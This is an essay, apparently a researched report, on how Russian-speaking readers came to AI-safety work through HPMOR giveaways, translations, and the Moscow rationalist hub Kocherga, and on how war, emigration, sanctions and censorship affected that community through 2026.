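Samin says the second of these statements is false. By his account, he had no connection with the grant, was surprised to learn of it in 2019, and used no effective altruist money to print his copies. Yagudin may have spoken to one of the campaign's 200 or so helpers without Samin knowing, or Habryka may have misunderstood the application. If Samin is right, Habryka had less reason to trust the team than he thought. In January 2025, a critic still assumed that the $28,000 had paid for Samin's books and attacked him for never contacting the recipients.

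A reader of Habryka's explanation had objected at length, saying they thought the proposal "feels right" but lacked the evidence effective altruists usually demand. The critic asked why, if the aim was to bring contestants into the movement, they should be given a novel that barely mentions effective altruism. *Doing Good Better* or *The Life You Can Save* would be cheaper, and a link to a Peter Singer talk would cost nothing. The critic also argued that if the aim was to teach reasoning, winners of mathematics contests needed it less than almost anyone. The critic later clarified that the gift might do some good, but that nobody had shown it would do more than the alternatives.

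On the practical points, Yagudin replied that he had made no promises to the contests' organisers and had only asked whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor. He thought they would not have accepted any of the other titles as a prize. They were open to HPMOR largely because they had read it themselves.

Habryka's colleague Ben Pace responded to the claim that the winners could already reason. He wrote that many of his fellow students at Oxford could do difficult calculations but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. HPMOR was meant to teach that further skill. Yudkowsky's rule for this kind of fiction is that the hero should succeed by thinking in ways a reader could copy.

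Habryka argued that grantmakers should fund what they believe will work best, even when they cannot fully explain their reasons to strangers. He also thought it would be wrong to pressure teenagers to join a movement, and that a good novel was a better gift than a recruiting pamphlet.

Yagudin described the aim slightly differently. He shared the worry that the novel had too little to do with effective altruism, and hoped to compensate with a leaflet and invitations to summer programmes. But he was concerned about the movement's reputation, so he had not presented himself as an effective altruist when he approached the contests' organisers. Habryka's defence of the gift as a good book with no pressure attached would have been stronger if the organisers had known who was behind it and why.

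On the evidence, the critic was right, since neither Habryka nor Yagudin had measured how the novel affected its readers or compared buying it with other uses of the money. The giveaway could still have been a reasonable bet. If it led one of the 650 contestants into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else, that additional researcher would have cost $28,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a few months. If it led none of them there, the donor had only provided 650 teenagers with something to read. Neither side had data to show which had happened, and Samin doubted that Yagudin's team could contact the recipients afterwards.

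It is also unclear how many contestants received a copy. The girls' olympiad took place in April 2019, the month Habryka published his recommendation, so there was little time to get books to Kyiv. Because of the pandemic, contestants sat the 2020 IMO in their own countries that September. There was no prize ceremony in Saint Petersburg at which to hand out the books, so Yagudin would have had to post them around the world, find another use for them or return the money. Samin has mistakenly written that the 2020 IMO "was cancelled", and argues that most of the money should therefore have gone back.

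## How Russian-speaking readers came to AI risk

### Transhumanists and Turchin's books

Some Russians, including Alexey Turchin, the early translator of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, were worrying about AI before HPMOR existed. Turchin belonged to a circle of Russian transhumanists, many of whom hoped that technology would end ageing. People who expect technology to remake human life within decades already accept the part of the argument for AI risk that most people find hardest to believe, and only have to add that the change could go badly.

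Turchin also wrote books of his own, including *Война и ещё 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 other scenarios for the end of the world") in 2008 and *Структура глобальной катастрофы* ("The structure of the global catastrophe") about two years later. He treats AI as one of many ways civilisation could end, alongside nuclear war and engineered viruses. Russian readers could therefore buy a book that discussed the danger from AI several years before the translation of *Superintelligence*.

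It is hard to tell how many people took this route. Turchin helped organise the first LessWrong meetups in Moscow, so at least one person brought an interest in AI risk to the group from the start. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, Matyukhin lists local transhumanists among the groups Kocherga had ties with in 2018, and EA Russia counted an active transhumanist community among its advantages that year. But these mentions don't show that transhumanists led people to worry about AI, because both sources also mention the sceptics, whom nobody credits with doing so.

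### The claim that nearly everyone came through HPMOR

Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, asked for someone to follow up with the students who had received books from him. In the comments, he claimed that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin now working on AI safety had got into it because of HPMOR, though he described this as anecdotal.

Samin thinks the novel's main effect is to make mathematically minded teenagers act on a wish to save the world, though he was not sure this would work outside Russia. The novel also contains a few ideas about AI, which he considers less important. For example, the inscription on a magic mirror, read backwards, refers to "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Samin says remembering the mirror can help readers grasp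 a point about AI.

Two IMO medallists replied. One had come to AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier and called Samin's plan extremely reasonable. The other doubted that medallists were a useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. Neither said where they were from, so the first may not be a Russian-speaking reader.

Habryka had made a similar observation about his own community when he recommended a Long-Term Future Fund grant for Yagudin's giveaway. He wrote that a substantial number of the community's top people, including some who decided on the grants, had joined after feeling a deep connection to the novel.

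Even if Samin is exactly right about today's researchers, it does not follow that giving people the novel produces many new ones. People who read it and did nothing about AI have little reason to get in touch with him. By his own estimate, he got 250,000 people to read it. Suppose that 100 people of Russian origin work on AI safety and that every one of them came from this group. The rate would be:

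100 / 250,000 = 0.04%

That is one researcher for every 2,500 readers, and at that rate 1,500 olympiad winners would produce less than one researcher. Winners are probably much more likely than other readers to go into research, but nobody has measured the difference.

The novel may also get credit for choices it did not cause. EA Russia noted in 2018 that it was popular among students at mathematics camps. If 70% of these students had read it, about 70% of the AI safety researchers who came from the camps would have read it too, even if it had no influence on them. The useful comparison is between readers and non-readers. Suppose that 90% of the researchers had read it, against 70% of all the students:

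(0.90 / 0.70) / (0.10 / 0.30) ≈ 3.9

Readers would then be almost four times as likely as non-readers to have gone into the field. If only 75% of the researchers had read it, the ratio would be about 1.3. Even a high ratio would leave some doubt about the novel's influence, because a teenager who finishes such a long novel about scientific method may already be the kind of person AI safety attracts.

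Samin also ran the campaign to print HPMOR, which affects who contacts him. A couple of days before he made the claim, he heard from an IOI gold medallist working through ARENA, an AI safety training programme. Someone who came to AI risk through Bostrom's book or a machine learning degree has less reason to write to him.

In 2018 EA Russia planned to collect better data by counting how many people at its AI safety seminar, and at summer programmes for gifted students, had come because of free books. It also wanted to run a Russian version of the EA movement's international survey. It is unclear whether it did either. In May 2026 Samin published data on what Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR. He asks recipients to fill in a feedback form some time after the books arrive, but says the long-term effect is hard to measure. What people think of a novel is weak evidence about their careers,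 and those who enjoyed it are probably more likely to return the form.

### Bostrom's book, machine learning and reading in English

The Russian translation of *Superintelligence* had a Russian backer in the technology industry with no obvious connection to LessWrong. EA Russia wrote that a cybersecurity billionaire, presumably Eugene Kaspersky of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, had sponsored the translation and written a foreword. The group also knew of a leading Russian AI researcher, whom it did not name, who was sympathetic to alignment work. Its organisers took both as signs that Russian specialists might consider the subject fairly, but their accounts do not mention anyone who started working on AI safety because of the book.

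Ash Vardanian was a specialist who heard the argument and rejected it. A representative of the Russian EA group interviewed him in 2018 at a LessWrong meetup at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg. He had left physics three years earlier to build fast software for machine learning. He was going to a summer school on AI alignment in Prague, partly because it coincided with another trip. Asked whether he had read *Superintelligence*, he replied that he hardly read any fiction and mostly read scientific articles.

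Vardanian argued that a weaker mind cannot understand a stronger one, so there is no point in discussing what a machine much cleverer than people would do. He compared this to expecting a worm to understand human thoughts. This is a poor reason not to worry, because a beginner at chess who cannot predict Stockfish's moves can still safely predict that Stockfish will win. The argument from instrumental convergence also doesn't require guessing the machine's plan.

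He was more concerned about what governments, religions and businesses would do with weaker systems. He also thought that many programmers did not understand their own models, which tend to fail on unusual inputs, often the ones that matter most. He wanted a high barrier to entry, as at a nuclear power plant, where nobody gives an intern free use of the controls. Yet he had no faith in oversight bodies and planned to keep working on AI. When he republished the interview in 2025, he was still building AI infrastructure, and the reflections he added did not revisit extinction. A single refusal is no better evidence than a single conversion, but organisers are much less likely to record refusals because people who disagree seldom join.

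Other readers may have needed nothing in Russian. A commenter on Tapatakt's posts recalled that most students at university, especially the most productive ones, already read in English. A Russian student could go from reading an English-language blog to a job in California without ever visiting LessWrong.ru or Kocherga, so neither the translators nor the organisers would know.

### Between reading and working

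The small Moscow EA team of 2016 had an online task board but no agreed purpose, and its introductory talks quickly got stale. According to *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, members who thought AI safety was the only cause that mattered wanted to study mathematics and computer science and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI or a similar organization. Others thought people could do useful work without being hardcore rationalists, and that the team should perhaps support local causes. The members who hoped to move abroad had little reason to work on those causes, and the team drifted apart.

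Matyukhin and others tried several times to restart effective altruism (EA) in Russia, but had not succeeded by 2018. He thought it needed people more than money. In his view, one enthusiastic person with managerial skills and ten hours a week could have made it much more active, but he was not sure the community had such a person.

Matyukhin wrote in 2018 that Alexey Ivanov, in Saint Petersburg, was doing most of the work of promoting effective altruism (EA) in Russia. Ivanov looked after its online resources and organised introductory talks and AI safety meetups. He or another organiser, Alexander, spoke at a discussion in the city every week. Ivanov also coordinated EA Russia's work with animal welfare groups, so AI safety was only one of his responsibilities.

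By October 2018, EA Russia had 1,500 followers on VK and the email addresses of 2,000 people who had downloaded the Russian version of the 80,000 Hours careers guide. Its organisers concluded that plenty of people had heard of EA but had no close connection with it. They planned to spend less effort on social media and weekly lectures, and more on weekend events and individual conversations.

They had a more detailed plan for AI safety. An organiser called Misha, probably Yagudin, would study the technical literature from December to March if he received a grant. Over the following six to eight months he would speak at a seminar on reinforcement learning at Yandex, teach two to four short courses at mathematics camps, and start a weekly reading group in Moscow for olympiad winners. He would then talk to the most promising members individually and invite them to programmes such as the AI Safety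 Camp. This would have given students who had enjoyed a book a way to pursue the subject further, but it is unclear how much of the plan he carried out.

EA Russia had also collected about 650 email addresses of olympiad winners. It planned to send them crowdfunded copies of HPMOR, each with a bookmark for a service that suggests useful thesis topics. Its organisers evidently expected to take part in Samin's giveaway, which makes his denial of any coordination with Yagudin a little harder to accept. However, they may have planned this without agreeing it with him.

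More than six years later, Samin had a list more than twice as long, and nobody was using it. He had preferred giving books directly to students rather than to schools, partly because he would then have the students' contact details. But Samin reported that by January 2025 the only follow-up had been an email telling some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows. Samin had no time to do more, and said that everyone else in the Russian-speaking EA community was busy.

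He wanted a Russian-speaking researcher to go through the IMO and IOI medallists, send the more promising ones a short summary of the extinction risk, and offer each a call. He thought this would be a slightly better use of most such researchers' time than their technical work. There were just over 60 medallists, so spending an hour on each would take about a week and a half, which is little time if even one of them goes on to do a year of useful research.

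One commenter thought picking out valuable people to recruit sounded like a cult tactic. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about the problem and decide for themselves whether to work on it.

Aidar Toktargazin, a master's student in robotics in Kazakhstan, raised $761 in 2025 and bought 22 English-language books about AI for university professors, graduate students and heads of laboratories. The books cost about $34 each, including delivery. Most of the professors did not speak Russian, and he thought a cheaper Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was not worth waiting for. He gave all the books away, but did not say in his public updates what the recipients thought of them.

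Someone who offered him spare copies of HPMOR, evidently Samin or a colleague, told him that Corpus had bought the Russian rights to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Russian edition has since appeared, and Samin has bought 1,500 copies. Apparently in 2026, he emailed 1,700 olympiad winners who had already received HPMOR and offered them the new book. Within days he had shipped 173 printed copies and sent out 43 electronic ones:

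(173 + 43) / 1,700 ≈ 13%

About one in eight quickly accepted a book whose title is a warning that AI will kill everyone. This is better evidence of interest in AI risk than requesting a Harry Potter novel, though accepting a free book requires no commitment. The offer was also the first follow-up about AI risk to reach the whole list. Samin has not reported anyone making the calls he proposed.

### Whether talented people should leave Russia

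Any of these students who decides to work on AI safety must also decide where to do it. Habryka hoped that the Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Kocherga would help talented Russians join the English-speaking groups where he expected most of the progress. Researchers need colleagues who can find their mistakes, and even a small EA team could not stay together in Moscow. Many of the Russians concerned also wanted to move abroad. In a 2018 appeal for donations, Matyukhin said that one way Kocherga might benefit the movement in the United States was through people moving there.

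War and sanctions strengthened this case. *Let Russians go abroad*, a post on the EA Forum, mentions a Russian machine learning researcher who worked on an AI safety grant until sanctions ended it, and invites employers to hire him abroad or remotely. The post mainly proposes that NATO countries make it easier for Russians to enter, partly to deprive the Russian government of technical talent.

The anonymous post *AI researchers from Russia looking for a new home* goes further and suggests that moving as many of them as possible would be good for AI safety. This is less obvious, because the researchers specialised in areas like language processing and computer vision, and many of them would probably speed up AI development if they worked at Western companies. Someone who mainly fears what the Russian state would do with AI may accept that, but someone who thinks any superintelligence would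 be fatal should not. EA Russia's measures of success had the same problem, since it planned to count people who found jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI whether or not they worked on safety.

The best argument for staying in Russia is that some things can only be done there. Habryka accepted this, especially for government policy on AI, though he found such work hard to evaluate. EA Russia pointed out that Russia is one of the few countries where people can work on nuclear security. Samin argued that HPMOR was already well known in some circles, which would make it easier to persuade some future Russian machine learning researchers not to work on anything that might kill everyone or prompt other countries to build such a thing.

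EA Russia also planned to count people concerned about safety who worked at leading Russian technology companies or in the military. It called this "mission hedging", meaning putting resources where they will be most useful if things go badly. An engineer in Russia who understands alignment will have achieved little if the country never builds dangerous AI. But if it does, that engineer may be one of the few people who can object to a reckless project from the inside, which a researcher at MIRI could not do.

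This would work only if Russian developers came close to building dangerous systems and their managers listened. The strongest systems today are American and Chinese. An engineer who objects inside a military laboratory may lose the job, having already helped with the project. Policy work looks much harder than it did in 2018. One commenter advising Samin guessed that looking for policy people in Russia would fail, either because it was dangerous or because there were fewer of them. The commenter suggested that Russians might have more success influencing how China thinks about AI. Samin, a former opposition activist, no longer lives in Russia and thinks the authorities would probably imprison him if he went back.

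Moving is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to do technical research, although each organiser who leaves makes it harder to find and advise the next student. The case for building knowledge inside Russia is stronger for engineers who plan to stay anyway. A talk at Yandex or a $5 delivery can reach them without asking anyone to give up a research career abroad, and their knowledge would be useful if their employers ever came close to the frontier.

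## Keeping the community together after February 2022

### What the pandemic ended and what the war ended

In about 2024, a reader found *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, Matyukhin's old appeal for Kocherga, and asked whether the place was still active, as the last comment was six years old. Matyukhin replied that it was not. The organisers had closed the premises during the pandemic and continued online for two years. He left Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and the project had been "mostly dead" since then. A few months before his reply, the organisers had shut the last chats and archived the website. He sometimes thought of writing a final account of the project but doubted that he would.

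The pandemic closed Kocherga's basement, ending the drop-in visits and the rent payments, but events continued. Kocherga was still holding 8 to 12 a week in 2021, and the Sequences reading club kept notes until February 2022. The war then ended most of the remaining activity. The chats continued for about two years after the events stopped, so some members were probably still talking to one another.

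In 2018 Matyukhin had listed a "healthy community with a high bus factor" among Kocherga's successes. Programmers use "bus factor" for the number of people a project could lose before it collapsed. He had some grounds for the claim, because other members ran many of the events without him. But he was the legal owner, the main source of money and the author of the software that announced the events. In 2022 other members were also leaving. He does not say how many of the other organisers emigrated, so it is unclear whether Kocherga depended on him too heavily or lost too many people at once.

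### How many people left

Roughly one million people have left Russia since 2022, according to *Books are at the heart of everything*, a May 2026 article in Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper that Russian journalists publish from exile. That is about 0.7% of Russia's population. The article gives no source for the estimate or figure for how many have returned.

The share of people who left was much higher in technology. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital minister, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the staff of IT companies, were abroad. He had no reason to exaggerate the loss. He added that most of them still worked for Russian employers.

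The rationalists had met in Yandex's office and recruited among olympiad winners, so the 10% figure is probably the better guide to their losses. About 150 people used the community's chat in a typical week in 2018. If 0.7% of them had emigrated, the community would have lost one person, and if 10% had, it would have lost 15. Losing 15 people would be painful but would not by itself close a club. The damage was probably worse, because organisers were more likely than other members to speak English and know people abroad.

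### Payments, postage and the press

Much of Kocherga's outside money came from abroad. Donors could pledge through Patreon or pay into Matyukhin's personal PayPal account, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000. In March 2022 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard suspended business in Russia, and sanctions cut many large Russian banks off from foreign transfers. Anyone trying to reopen a venue in Moscow would now struggle to collect a grant like the one that kept Kocherga open until 2020. Foreign money also carries a legal risk, because the Russian state can label recipients "foreign agents".

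Russian residents have also been unable to send money abroad since at least the end of 2022, so an organiser who has emigrated cannot easily collect contributions from members who stayed.

Postage is a smaller problem, but it affects the same people. Samin's remaining copies of HPMOR are for Russian readers, and each reader who emigrated became eight to ten times as expensive to reach. Even at $40 a set, his lowest estimate for postage abroad, sending the 6,000 sets he had left in January 2025 to emigrants would cost:

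6,000 × $40 = $240,000

That is more than the $175,000 that the whole campaign raised.

Samin had also relied on news outlets and popular-science channels with millions of followers, some run by people who had read the novel or heard good things about it. After the invasion, the authorities banned several of these outlets and channels. Samin thought at the time that the bans mattered little, because followers could still read the posts on Telegram. He hoped that, if everything went well, posts about the free copies might get as many as 30,000 more people to read HPMOR online.

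He may have been too relaxed about the bans. Russia declared Meduza, which had reported on his crowdfunding record in 2018, an "undesirable organisation" in January 2023, and Russians can now be fined for sharing its articles. This doesn't affect its readers abroad, but it gives students in Russia a good reason not to share links.

### The law on books

Late in 2022 Russia extended its ban on LGBT "propaganda" to books for adults. Samin could not tell whether HPMOR was at risk, which was one reason he hurried to give copies away. The novel has a few passing references to same-sex relationships, and the law does not specify how much such content makes a book illegal.

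The book that provoked the law had a similar history to HPMOR. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, Kateryna Sylvanova and Elena Malisova first published *Pioneer Summer*, a romance between two young men at a Soviet summer camp, on a fan-fiction site in 2017. Popcorn Books, a Moscow imprint for young adults, printed it in 2021 and sold more than 200,000 copies in six months, nearly ten times HPMOR's print run. In May 2022 a pro-war writer accused it of insulting Soviet symbols and threatened to burn down the publisher's office. Members of parliament demanded an investigation, a state television presenter read passages aloud, and within weeks parliament was considering the new law.

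By May 2026 the pressure had spread well beyond novels about gay teenagers:

- Three former employees of Popcorn Books had spent a year under house arrest and faced prison sentences of about ten years.
- Eksmo, the large publisher that had bought Popcorn Books and then closed it, was itself under investigation. In April the authorities raided its offices and detained its chief executive.
- Publishers, shops and libraries had withdrawn hundreds of titles under direct or indirect pressure, including works by Dostoevsky, Oscar Wilde and Stephen King.
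- E-book sellers had begun putting warnings on Gogol, Bulgakov and Pushkin because of another law, against "drug propaganda".
- Customs officers in Saint Petersburg had seized a shipment of British children's books, among them *The Dinosaurs Who Met Santa Claus*, to look for extremism.

A smaller case is the most worrying one for HPMOR. In 2025 the authorities fined a well-known Saint Petersburg bookshop for selling two books by Susan Sontag and one by Olivia Laing, none of which was banned. People can therefore get into trouble for stocking a book that is not on any list. Nobody has reported action against HPMOR, and shops do not sell it. But Samin has sent many sets to public libraries, and librarians are also under pressure.

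By contrast, the authorities have shown no sign of objecting to books about AI risk, and a state-funded news site has repeated Soares's warning that AI may destroy humanity. The Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went ahead. However, its publisher, Corpus, is an imprint of AST, which belongs to the same group as Eksmo, so a prosecution over a teenage romance could unintentionally disrupt the publication of books on AI.

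### Meetups at home and abroad

Russian writers and publishers in exile have built places to meet. About 4,000 people came to a Russian-language book fair in Berlin in May 2026, and independent shops sell uncensored Russian books in Tel Aviv, Istanbul, Almaty, Riga and other cities. No Russian-speaking rationalist has announced anything comparable, such as a second Kocherga abroad. Emigrants could join existing LessWrong groups in their new cities, but these often hold discussions in English, which few of the Moscow members spoke well.

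Meetup lists on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers overlap heavily with LessWrong's, are the best available evidence of where people regrouped. Volunteers offer to host a meetup in their city, and the blog publishes the times and places. *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021) listed three Russian cities. *Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities*, published a few weeks after the invasion, and *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022), published that autumn, listed none.

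The table compares Russia with six cities where many emigrants settled: Tbilisi, Yerevan, Belgrade, Almaty, Istanbul and Limassol. It leaves out places such as Berlin and Tel Aviv, which were already on the list in 2021.

| List | Cities worldwide | In Russia | In the six emigrant cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 170 | Moscow, Saint Petersburg, Rostov-on-Don | None |
| Spring 2022 | about 70 | None | Istanbul |
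| Autumn 2022 | 205 | None | Tbilisi, Belgrade, Istanbul, Limassol |
| Spring 2023 | over 80 | None | Belgrade |
| Autumn 2023 | 183 | Moscow | Belgrade, Istanbul |

The spring lists are short, so a missing city means little there. The autumn lists are easier to compare. If Russia had kept its 2021 share, the list for autumn 2022 would have had three or four Russian cities:

205 × 3 / 170 ≈ 3.6

Instead it had none, while the six emigrant cities went from no entries to four. This fits a community that moved abroad. But each entry needs only one volunteer, so seven people could account for the whole change.

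Not all the hosts were emigrants from Russia. The Istanbul host in autumn 2022 wrote that they did not live there and were working remotely while travelling. In *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2023* (2023), the Belgrade host was EA Serbia, a local group, which asked guests to bring coloured eggs for a Serbian Easter game. By that autumn, according to *Meetups Everywhere 2023* (2023), the group was meeting every month to discuss two topics, such as life extension and healthy relationships. The Limassol host used a Russian email provider, which hints that they came from Russia but does not establish it.

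It is also hard to tell from an entry how many people came. *Tbilisi, Georgia* (lakesare, 2022) announced the first Tbilisi meetup for that September, and before it took place two people had marked themselves as going and three as maybe. Two years later, a visitor went to the café named in *Tbilisi, Georgia* (2024) and found nobody, not even the host, though they wondered whether they had come to the wrong place. *Tbilisi, Georgia* (2026) lists another meetup planned in the spring of 2026, at a vegan café.

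A city missing from a list may still have had a meetup. In autumn 2024 the Moscow organisers were late in scheduling theirs, but they posted an announcement, *Moscow*, inviting people to a coffee shop on Baumanskaya Street on 6 October. Some hosts in Russia may also have preferred not to publish their contact details on an American blog, especially in 2022. Yerevan and Almaty do not appear in any of the five lists in the table, although both cities took in large numbers of Russians. Rationalists there may meet through private Russian-language chats, or not at all.

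The lists are therefore good evidence that readers in Russia stopped advertising meetups for a while and that someone in Moscow began advertising them again in 2023. They cannot show how many people moved or where most of them went.

### An office in Belgrade

In Belgrade, Dušan Nešić, the founder of EA Serbia, set up a shared office for AI safety researchers after unusually cheap premises became available. The announcement, *AI Safety Hub Serbia Soft Launch*, names CEEALAR as the project to copy. CEEALAR is a former hotel in the English seaside town of Blackpool where people can live cheaply while they study or do research. Russians may find it hard to get a British visa, but many Russians and Chinese were already living in Serbia because of its visa policy.

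Nešić's *AI Safety Hub Serbia Official Opening* (2023) invited full-time tenants that October and gave priority to citizens of countries such as Russia and China. A place in the office cost €150 a month, about half the usual price in Belgrade, and he offered subsidies to people who could not pay. The whole office cost about €550 a month with utilities, or €600 with a weekly cleaner, so four tenants paying full price would have covered it. Six people could work there comfortably, and up to 14 could fit for a meeting.

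The visa rules are unusual. Most Western visitors can stay in Serbia for three months out of every six. According to Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers*, the office's appeal for funds, Russians and Chinese can stay as long as they like if they cross the border once a month, a trip that costs about €25 and takes three hours. The alternative is a residence permit, at about €500 to start and €300 a month in tax, which also brings health and social insurance. For a year's stay, the two options compare as follows:

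Border trips: 12 × €25 = €300, and 36 hours of travelling

Residence permit: €500 + 12 × €300 = €4,100

A researcher waiting for an American or European visa could thus keep working cheaply in nearly the same time zone as colleagues in the European Union. At least one Russian came to Belgrade for this reason in 2023, though Nešić was unsure how much the early visitors used the office. He also knew of at least one Russian researcher already living in Serbia without an office who might want to use this one.

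Nešić had expected about five people to be in the office at any time. Some months after it opened, it had one full-time user and one newcomer, and he called the lack of other sign-ups "underwhelming". Over the following months, a researcher from Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, came for a week, and another researcher stayed for about two months. Two events and a further visit fell through. One regular user was being considered for a job at Timaeus, and a team drafting a Serbian law on AI safety met in the office about once a month.

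Part of the problem was timing. Nešić wrote that if the office had existed in 2022, Russian and Ukrainian researchers could have gathered there while they looked for somewhere permanent. It opened 20 months after the invasion, when most of those who wanted to leave had presumably found another place. He now presented it partly as insurance in case researchers had to flee some country in the future. This is a reasonable argument for something so cheap, but it makes the office hard to judge, because an office kept for emergencies would be expected to sit empty between them. An unplanned benefit, he found, was that Serbian academics and politicians took him more seriously once he had premises.

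In 2024 the office ran out of money for rent, and Nešić covered the shortfall himself. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the movement grow, paid for other work by EA Serbia but not for the office. Austin Chen of Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support, gave another $1,100. He worried that small sums like this would keep the office open without making it busy enough to be valuable. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page shows $10,500 raised in total, enough for about a year and a half of rent. Nobody was paid to run the office, and Nešić wanted to hire a half-time manager to promote it and organise courses. It is unclear whether he found the money or whether the office is still open.

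### What still works in 2026

The most recent announcement of a meetup inside Russia is YanLyutnev (2025), *Astral Codex Ten meetup in Kaliningrad (Russia)*, which invited readers to the conference room of a public library on 12 April 2025. Only the host had marked themselves as going, though others may have come without replying. The host chose a public library and advertised the address, which suggests that they saw no great danger in holding such a discussion openly. Kaliningrad, however, is a city of half a million people, far from the community's old centres in Moscow and Saint Petersburg.

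Work that one person can do from anywhere has lasted better than meetups, which need a venue and a group of people who live in the same city. Tapatakt was still translating AI safety texts in 2025, and LessWrong.ru still copies new posts from the American site automatically. Samin can still get books delivered in Russia from abroad, most recently *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A student in Russia who becomes interested in AI risk can therefore still get the main books and essays in Russian. Finding people to discuss them with is much harder than in 2018, when the student could have gone to Kocherga on any evening of the week or asked a question in the community's chat.
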